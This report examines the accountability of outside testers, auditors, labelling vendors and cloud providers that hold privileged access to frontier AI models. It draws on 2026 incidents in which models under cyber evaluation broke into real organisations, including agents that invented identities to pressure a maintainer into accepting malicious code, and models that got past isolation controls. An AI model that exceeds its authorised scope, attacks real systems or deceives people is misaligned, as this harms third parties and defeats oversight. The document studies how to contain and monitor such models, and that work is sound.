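# Accountability of outside testers, auditors and cloud providers with privileged access to frontier AI models

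## Which outside firms have privileged access, and what accountability requires

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most people use these models through a chat window or a paid interface, with filters around the model and monitoring of what passes through. A few outside firms have much more access, called privileged access. Some receive models before release, or reduced-safeguard models, which run without the filters and monitoring. Others read internal records, or own the machines that hold a model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training and which let anyone who copies them run the model. Developers grant privileged access because they need people to look for dangerous abilities, check safety claims, write training data and keep the computers running.

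The same access lets a contractor do harm by leaking a secret, losing control of a model under test, or vouching for something untrue. Outsiders will often have no way to tell that this has happened. The firm is accountable if someone can then make it explain what it did and face some consequence.

### The firms and what they reach

Evaluators measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-teamers are evaluators who do this by attacking the model or its safeguards. METR, a non-profit evaluator, is known for estimating the length of tasks that a model can finish unaided. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" variant and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer). OpenAI also sent updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

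OpenAI has its own testers, but its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against self-confirmation as one reason to add outsiders. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, adds that outsiders bring methods the developer did not choose, and expertise or staff that it lacks. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's state evaluator, the AI Security Institute, points to the national-security knowledge that a public body can bring. It also describes the science as too young for a test to certify a model as safe, which limits what anyone can fairly hold a tester accountable for.

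Testing only the finished model misses important risks. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

An auditor checks a developer's claims or practices against a standard and gives an opinion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. They argue that publication cannot replace this access because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which they equate with the best of current practice,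 the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to perform that audit. Several contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in the demand for it, but this does not weaken the argument about confidential evidence.

The roles of evaluator and auditor overlap in practice. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published, to behave as badly as possible and had outsiders review the method and results. Few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment.

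Data-labelling vendors supply contract staff, sometimes thousands, who write example answers and hostile prompts and rank a model's responses. These staff do not need the weights, but they may see an unreleased model's responses and the instructions that define a good one. A competitor could infer from these what the developer is training for. Developers outsource the work because demand varies between projects and spans many languages and professions.

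Security contractors include penetration testers, who break into a company's systems with its permission, and specialists called in after a real break-in. Both learn where the company's defences are weak, information that would be especially valuable to a thief. Companies hire outsiders because an in-house team tends to test a system with the same assumptions it used to build it. Some of these firms also test models. Irregular, for example, assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI.

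Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google (itself a developer) own data centres in which developers train and run models. Few developers could finance enough data centres of their own. A cloud provider's access is physical and administrative, and it has no reason to query the model or read the developer's documents. How it stores the weights needs separate treatment.

### Levels of access

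There are now terms for describing how much access a firm has, at least for evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. A black-box evaluator sends queries and reads outputs, as a customer would, but often uses a version that customers can't get. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds the rest, namely the activations (the model's internal values as it processes a text) and the gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the result).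 Charnock and colleagues combine these types of access with information and time into three Access Levels, each including the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the evaluator learns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it before release; read its chain of thought; use versions from earlier in training or without training to refuse; switch filters off | Standing instructions and tools; topics in and out of the training data; statements about internal tests; design and performance of the safety filters | At least 20 business days |
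| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune it; change how it selects tokens; see token probabilities and the filters' responses | Tool configurations and run-time settings; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change activations; use gradients; fine-tune towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing; test the filters separately | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

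They interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers only to "appropriate" access, as requiring at least AL1. Actual access has fallen short of AL1. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even at AL3, the evaluator need not hold the weights. It can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's premises. The scale therefore doesn't cover possession of the weights, and it leaves out the firm that physically hosts them. A cloud provider may know less about a model than an AL1 tester does, yet be the firm whose failure would result in the loss of the entire model.

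In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Developers have since widened access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, under agreements OpenAI announced in November, assessors can receive source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. One of the assessors, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs, which would normally require seeing their internals. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, but withheld customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

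### What deeper access buys, and what it exposes

Some of the gain in rigour can be calculated. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. A black-box tester who draws 500 replies has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 500), and needs about 3,000 replies to cut that chance to 5 per cent. A tester who can see token probabilities can calculate the answer's probability in a single pass, by having the model score the answer and multiplying the token probabilities together.

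This works only for answers that the tester thought to write down. Fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the worst case, because a little extra training can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts leave hidden. In openly published models, white-box methods have exposed harmful behaviour that queries missed. Documents cannot make up for shallow access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, which is very hard to find by querying even for an evaluator who has read the full training data. Testers with enough time to rerun a suspicious result are also less likely to report a danger that does not exist.

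Each of these tools also creates a risk of leaks or misuse. Token probabilities let a patient evaluator work out a model's size and parts of its design. Fine-tuning experiments produce data sets and methods for defeating safeguards, which an attacker could use if the evaluator stored them carelessly. A dishonest employee with access to a model that never refuses requests could use it in a real cyberattack. With activations and gradients, an evaluator might in extreme cases reconstruct some of the weights. People who test for several developers can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

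Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and AL2 "clearly within reach" today. They would contain the risk with temporary accounts, access limited to what each role needs, logs of who opened what, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. Experiments support the gain in rigour, but the claim that safeguards will hold rests largely on analogy with other industries. A red-teamer who loses a recipe for defeating a model's filters may have handed a stranger a working tool, which is not usually true of a bank examiner who loses a file.

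### What makes a firm accountable

The definition of accountability used here comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens wanted to find out whether European institutions answered to anyone, but thought the word was being used too loosely for any good intention. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

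For a contractor, the forum might be the developer's security team, a court, a regulator or an accrediting body. Bovens allows the obligation to be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The consequence may be a fine or only a ruined reputation, and it need not come from the forum itself, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves parliament to act on it. But consequences must be possible, which for him separates being held to account from merely supplying information.

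Lindberg criticizes the actor-and-forum wording as an older idea reinvented under a new name, and says it blurs the difference between accountability and other limits on an actor's freedom. He also objects to writers who take "sanction" to mean only punishment. However, the wording is useful for contractors. In the older idea, a principal delegates a task to an agent and calls the agent to account for it, but contractors can also be accountable to parties that delegated nothing to them, such as a court hearing a case against a careless tester or the public that relied on an auditor's report.

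Independence, security, transparency, liability and control can each be mistaken for accountability. Independence is freedom from the party being judged. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it as a requirement and rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company. An evaluator could meet that requirement and still answer to nobody, because independence removes the developer as judge of the findings without supplying another judge. Security is a condition of a firm's systems, and a firm can maintain it without explaining itself to anyone. Transparency helps because a forum needs information, but publishing a report does not by itself bring its author before a body with the right to question them. Liability is a legal duty to make good a loss. It is one possible consequence of being held to account, but an insurer may settle the claim before anyone has explained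 anything, and a tester could instead lose its accreditation over sloppy work that caused no financial loss. Bovens also distinguishes control, which can operate in advance, as when a developer limits a tester's account without hearing any explanation from the tester.

Any arrangement with a contractor raises four questions: to whom is the firm answerable, for what, on what evidence, and with what consequence? These differ slightly from Bovens's questions, which include who the actor is and why it feels obliged. Evidence gets its own question here because the party under scrutiny often controls the records. The actor can still be hard to identify. If an unreleased model leaks, it may have passed through the developer, an evaluator and the evaluator's own suppliers. Bovens calls this difficulty the problem of many hands. One remedy he describes is to hold the organisation as a whole to account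 and let it assign responsibility among its own people.

### Each side checks the other

A labelling vendor or a cloud provider mostly answers to the developer that pays it. An evaluator or auditor, by contrast, checks the developer and is checked by it. The evaluator examines the developer's models and safety claims, much as an audit office would, and depends on a board, a regulator or the public to act on its findings. The developer has to examine the evaluator's security, because what it hands over could do damage if the wrong people got it.

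The second duty addresses a real risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR's researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

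A measure that protects secrets can also undermine an evaluation. Suppose a developer, Halden, hires an evaluator, Brook, to find out whether Halden's monitoring would catch a model tampering with its own tests. To prevent leaks, Halden lists twelve employees Brook may speak with and requires a manager's consent for anyone else. An engineer who is not on the list knows that the monitoring skipped one cluster of machines for three weeks. She would have mentioned this in casual conversation, but she won't ask a manager for permission to do so. No secrets leak, but Brook never learns of the gap and truthfully reports that monitoring covered every run Brook examined.

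All four questions about secrecy have answers. Brook is accountable to Halden for what its staff disclose, Halden's access logs provide the evidence, and Brook could lose the contract. For monitoring, Halden is accountable to Brook, but on evidence that Halden itself selected.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 let it select the employees to whom Apollo Research may speak and, in many cases, approve the members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, though the rule about employees comes from Apollo's own announcement.) NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee approaches Apollo's assessors without prior approval, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.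 OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, but that helps only assessors who already know whom to ask for. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A confidentiality agreement could restrict what the evaluator repeats from these interviews while leaving it free to choose whom to interview.

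## Responsibility for containing a model under test

If a test environment fails to contain a model, the harm falls on people who never agreed to take part in a test, whereas a leaked secret mostly harms the developer that confided it. The danger is greatest in cybersecurity evaluations, where the evaluator tells the model to break into computers and the developer has removed the filters that would normally stop it. When one firm supplies the model and another runs the machines, each can easily assume that the other has checked that the environment is secure. In 2026 this happened to four developers that used the same evaluator, Irregular.

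### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular builds simulated company networks for capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator hides a piece of information, the flag, on one of the machines, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic gave the first public account of what went wrong in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026.

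Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, which it groups into three incidents, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In four of these, the model broke into the same company, which had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. All six runs involved Irregular's environment. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

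Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which came from a run in April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing.

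Neither firm knew about the connection until this search, according to Anthropic. Anthropic says it would have helped to test every path to the internet before the evaluations began, watch the logs during the runs, and read transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. It adds that both firms could have done more of this reading. Irregular also admits that it checked the fictional company's name but missed the real website.

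The weak point was that Anthropic wrote the prompt while Irregular controlled the network. Anthropic could therefore verify its factual claim to the model only by testing Irregular's machines or asking for proof, and it apparently did neither thoroughly enough to find the error.

Anthropic sometimes calls the cause a "misconfiguration" and sometimes a "misunderstanding" between the two firms. If both firms wanted a sealed network and Irregular set it up wrongly, the error was Irregular's. If Irregular thought the exercise called for internet access and Anthropic thought it didn't, they had failed to agree on a specification, and both are responsible. The public accounts don't make clear which happened. Anthropic has said it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, following the engineering custom of reviewing accidents without assigning blame. That custom encourages candour,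 but it doesn't determine who must prove that the network is sealed next time.

The problem showed up in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, so reading transcripts afterwards was unlikely to catch it. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the transcripts has a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9^6). The open connection was much easier to find, because it was there whether or not a model used it. Someone could have found it by trying to load an outside web page from inside the environment.

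Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In a reassessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, the company disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Staff had noticed the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, which was to investigate independently. Preparing for an outside investigation thus improved Anthropic's evidence before METR had asked any questions. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

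In the reassessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July diagnosis. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. It now thinks it accepted those statements too readily. Its Mythos 5 model continued despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed the run with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents. Containment is more important as a result, because an evaluator can't rely on the model to notice that isolation has failed and stop.

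### One vendor, four developers

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported an incident at Irregular, which had notified it on 29 July. An OpenAI model, also told that it had no internet access, had broken into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI stated that this was separate from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the breach arose in its internal evaluations, where models got around controls meant to isolate them, whereas at Irregular there was no working control. METR has investigated the Hugging Face breach separately.

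Press accounts often confused the two. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey, reporting for Reuters on 5 August, identified the Hugging Face incident as OpenAI's case and contrasted it with the misconfiguration that had affected Anthropic and Meta, although OpenAI had disclosed its own case involving Irregular the day before. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, described all three companies' incidents as occurring in internal evaluations. Where an incident occurred matters greatly for accountability, because OpenAI alone answers for a boundary it built.

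On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test at Irregular. Google's case was the last to emerge. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular had confirmed that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue.

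| Developer | How it learned of the problem | When the public learned | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, 23–24 July | 30 July; fourth incident on 9 September | Seven runs in four incidents |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | One real website |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular, late July | 5 August | One outside service |
| Google | Notice from Irregular, late July | 18 September | Three companies' systems |

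Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single fault disables several things that should fail independently, such as a pump and its backup on the same power supply. Suppose that any test environment has a one-in-ten chance of a faulty boundary. The chance that four developers are all affected is one in 10,000 if they use separate environments and one in ten if they share one. The average number of developers affected is 0.4 either way. Sharing lowers the chance that anyone is affected from 34 per cent to 10, but any fault then affects all four developers at once.

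That is a bad trade when the same firms depend on the vendor to find out whether their models are dangerous. After the incidents, Irregular paused the affected evaluations, and Anthropic paused all outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. Replacing Irregular is hard. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, relaying a CNBC report, put its staff at about 35 and described it as one of few specialised suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with it. Irregular was also well funded, having raised $80 million the previous September, according to EDRM (2026), an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence.

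A shared vendor also has the advantage that it can pass one customer's warning to all the others. Irregular told OpenAI about the fault two days after hearing of it from Anthropic. But someone had to find the fault first, and the shared machines were a single point of failure largely because every customer trusted them. The developers could have made discovery more likely by testing the boundary themselves. If each of the four had a 50% chance of noticing the open connection, and their tests were independent, the chance of all four missing it would have been one in sixteen.

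### Irregular's own account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents to one exercise, in which a model plays a malicious employee trying to reach a company's production database. Irregular gave the model the target's name and its address inside the simulated network. In most runs the model stayed inside that network, but in a few it targeted the real domain instead, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

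It also reports that a developer typically wants thousands of simulations on several models, with results in 48 to 72 hours, and that monitoring is difficult because a cyber evaluation consists of attacks, so ordinary security software raises an alarm at nearly everything the model is supposed to do. The deadline is a fair point, and a developer that sets it bears some responsibility for the checks that don't get done. The point about monitoring is weaker. In an environment that is meant to be sealed, any outgoing traffic other than the connection to the model is a fault, and testers can detect it without distinguishing legitimate attacks from illegitimate ones.

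Irregular maintains that the later disclosures are "not materially separate incidents" from the one Anthropic described first. This is reasonable as a statement about the cause, but the incidents were separate for the breached organisations. Anthropic also says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, so a single exercise with an unlucky name can't account for all of them. They had the open connection in common. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) points out that Irregular never gives a total of real-world attacks. It also reports a complaint by Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, that ambiguous wording made several compromises sound like one.

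On 7 August, a spokesperson for Irregular declined to say whether other clients had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said that it had already told the relevant developers in late July. In a written account that The Blaze dates to 14 August, Irregular says that it waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google's confirmation came five weeks after that date. Either Irregular revised the text later or the statement was wrong when it was made. The Record noted that the account carried no publication date.

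Irregular has an ordinary commercial reason for such reticence, since it works under contract for customers who expect it to keep their secrets. The public could judge Irregular only on what those customers chose to release, and Google took seven weeks longer than Anthropic to release anything. The customers have their own reason for delay, because disclosing a vendor's mistake also means disclosing that their model attacked someone.

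US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive on 7 August, requesting a written reply within a month. She asked how Irregular's environment was supposed to be isolated, what Meta's own isolation standards were, whether Meta's staff had watched the tests live, and who at Meta could approve a test with reduced safeguards. Addressing these questions to Meta was sensible because it chose both the model and the vendor, but it could not answer the first without Irregular's help. A developer that expects such questions has a reason to obtain evidence of the vendor's isolation measures before the test.

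Between the two firms, I would divide responsibility by control. -

The firm that runs the machines should have to show that the containment boundary works, and the developer should have to withhold the reduced-safeguard model until it has seen the proof. The two can settle in their contract who pays if either fails.

### A connection left open on purpose

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that week, with a different cause. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused,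 and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and nobody had misunderstood how the network was set up. The access was meant to let agents download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and acknowledged that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

After an error like Irregular's, a review should establish who was supposed to check the setting and whether they did. AISI's network was working as intended, but AISI had accepted a risk, so a review should establish who approved that decision, what they knew about the model, and when they were due to reconsider. Some of AISI's runs also involved an error, a mistake in the prompt that made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. This probably encouraged the agents to look elsewhere,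 although some agents with correct instructions did so too.

AISI's monitoring was not designed to watch evaluations, but its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. A week later, AISI published an account that gave the number of runs, the models involved and its own mistakes. The Record contrasted this with Irregular's post, which gave no comparable details. AISI was slower to tell the developers. OpenAI says it heard on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

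AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister answers for it in Parliament and committees can question its officials. No customer pays it to keep quiet, but a developer also can't threaten it with the loss of a fee. The developer can withdraw access to its models, and depends on ministers and Parliament to impose any other consequence. The people the agents targeted had no say in the evaluation or in the risk AISI accepted for them, which is a good reason for the decision to be open to public questioning.

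### Anthropic's conditions for its partners

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows.

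First, a cyber evaluation should by default run with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. This default would have forced AISI to justify its open connection. It would have made little difference at Irregular, where Anthropic already believed that the network was isolated.

Anthropic now wants partners to confirm the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. A simple check of the connection would have caught the fault at Irregular. The escape attempt addresses the kind of failure seen at Hugging Face, where the boundary existed but had a hole in it. Partners must also confirm that the exercise has a solution. This requirement is relevant to both sets of incidents, since several models at Irregular began looking elsewhere when they couldn't reach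 the intended target.

Anthropic also asks that each prompt list the permitted targets and actions and give the limits as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open, the statement "you do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while the instruction "you should not access the internet" still applies. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. When researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 run with added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

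Instructions are still a weak barrier. AISI's prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it didn't say how agents could use the internet. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of trials, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30 per cent. The models had always first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems. Even so, no one running thousands of tests should rely only on an instruction in the prompt to contain the model.

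The last practice is live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, with a monitor that is given the scope of the test and ends the run if the model leaves it. This is the only measure that would have helped in every case. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Fortune that she was taken aback that the developers hadn't been doing it. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but that a monitor which reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. Records of network traffic help here because the model's claims don't change them.

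Anthropic's later post calls these practices requirements but does not specify who inspects a partner's compliance or what happens if a partner skips a check. Without some record of each verification, Anthropic would again be relying on its partner's word.

### The case for realistic tests

Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a model may look less capable than it is if evaluators never allow it internet access. If a developer then releases the model with safeguards that are too weak, the harm could far exceed that of a few websites breached during testing.

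But an evaluator can allow some kinds of internet access and block others. AISI wanted its agents to download tools, which needs only a local copy of the tools or a connection limited to approved sites. The harmful actions involved creating accounts, sending messages and publishing code, none of which the stated purpose required. Filters are imperfect, since a site that offers downloads may also accept uploads, but they would have removed much of the risk with little effect on the test. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges.

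Some tests need internet access, such as those that measure how well a model gathers information about a target from the live web. An evaluator could run most trials sealed and a few with a connection under constant human supervision. The incident runs at Irregular each took between about 10 and 34 hours, so people could supervise dozens of such runs but not thousands. Anthropic allows such exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. AISI will now require an active justification for each one. Both rules at least require a decision that someone can later be asked to defend.

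Irregular has gone further, cutting off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Two outside experts quoted there disagreed about how new the problem is. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet a matter of basic controls, while Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, suspected that the field needs new best practices. Mittelsteadt is right about Irregular's open connection, but Fredrikson's point fits AISI better, because AISI followed the old practice and it was no longer safe.

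### The investigations

Irregular has promised a white paper on containing cyber evaluations, and Meta has promised a full retrospective. AISI said it intended to have METR review its incident. METR (2026) has also done an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during them.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the most detailed of these arrangements. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covered the use of AI in the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the investigation of the hacking incidents as a separate project. METR does not appear to have published its findings on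 the incidents by that date.

Those findings could settle how far the models were at fault. It may be harder to establish how fault should be divided between the two firms, because the access Anthropic describes covers its own transcripts and employees, while Irregular probably has the records of who configured the network and on whose instructions.

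## Vetting contractors' staff and their own suppliers

A sealed network does not stop a person with a valid login from copying what is on the screen. Confidentiality and proper use depend on whom a contractor hires, what those people can access, and whether anyone would notice misuse.

When hiring, an employer or an agency vets a candidate by checking their identity, criminal record, past jobs and references, and for sensitive work also their debts and foreign ties. These checks cover only the past, so they won't catch someone whose motives change after a year in the job, or an honest employee who types a password into a fake login page.

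In a 1975 article on computer security, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which holds that every user and every program should have only the access that the job requires. Someone who ranks pairs of ready-made answers doesn't need an open conversation with the model. A biologist whose job is to attack the model's biology filters does need one, perhaps with the filters off, but only until the project ends.

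Neither helps much with the risk from a contractor's own suppliers. The developer has no contract with these suppliers and often doesn't know who they are. Suppose a labelling vendor depends on 20 suppliers, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of a breach that reaches the vendor's data. If the breaches are independent, the vendor has a 33 per cent chance of at least one that year (1 − 0.98^20), however carefully it screens its own staff.

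### Eleven months without filters

Staff at labelling vendors work on websites called human feedback platforms. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from its own models. It disclosed that traffic through the company's feedback platforms had not been covered by an important safeguard, a set of classifiers that read traffic and block anything that could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on the feedback platforms until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated about 133 million exchanges.

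The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant for internal use only. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore had nothing to follow up, and an empty log looks the same whether everyone is behaving well or monitoring is off.

The vast majority of these people could also hold open-ended conversations, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic now writes that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is Anthropic's category for known, rather than novel, chemical and biological weapons. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a CB-1 threat actor could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

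How carefully a firm should screen someone depends on what that person will be able to do. A vendor that believes it is recruiting people to rate a filtered chatbot has little reason to screen for would-be bioterrorists. Anthropic couldn't have corrected that belief, because it didn't know that the filters were off.

Anthropic had anticipated the general problem. In plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, it proposed extra checks on any partner who needed looser safeguards. To make up for the missing filter, it would assess both the partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the work. In a summary of its safeguards, Anthropic also acknowledges that it lets some users work with models that these classifiers don't restrict. But the labelling staff got their exemption by accident, and a procedure for granting exemptions helps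 only when somebody knows there is one to grant.

### Reading the transcripts afterwards

After finding the gap, Anthropic used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to check every message a person had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad ends.

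This is good evidence against casual misuse. The search covered every human message, so if even one contractor in a thousand had openly asked for help with a weapon, staff should have found about 50 such people in the 62 transcripts.

The review is much weaker evidence about a careful adversary. Anthropic itself named a red-teaming job as a likely way in, yet the review mostly set red-teaming aside. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from people with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Reading all 378 would have been a small job, but it might not have settled much either, because a malicious red-teamer and a diligent one type the same questions, and a transcript doesn't record who they are or what they do with the answers.

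Reading the flagged transcripts shows how many of Sonnet 5's alarms were false, but not how many harmful messages it missed. Anthropic could estimate that number by planting known bad transcripts among the real ones and counting how many the model flags.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it reasons that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. But Anthropic also wants to keep customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, arguing that a dangerous project can consist of requests that each look harmless, so a monitor has to look across many of them. That undercuts its first argument, because a contractor with 2,700 exchanges could have spread a project over many short conversations.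 Anthropic's published counts are of transcripts rather than people, so they don't show whether this happened. Grouping the transcripts by worker, and then reading everything from those who asked most about biology, would give a better indication.

To its credit, Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere. Its first Risk Report, in February, left out the feedback platforms, and Anthropic has now raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects to how long the mistake lasted and how many people it reached as much as to the mistake itself.

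Outside inspection had also missed the problem. In February and March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic and found several new weaknesses, but this was a different system from the unfiltered platforms, which vendors' staff went on using during the test. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, has had the power to request an outside review of the Risk Reports, but it did not request one for the August report.

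The contractors were probably best placed to notice that no classifier was blocking the dangerous questions their red-teamers asked for months. They may have assumed that Anthropic wanted it that way. They had no simple way to ask Anthropic, and little reason to raise it with a vendor that knew even less than they did.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

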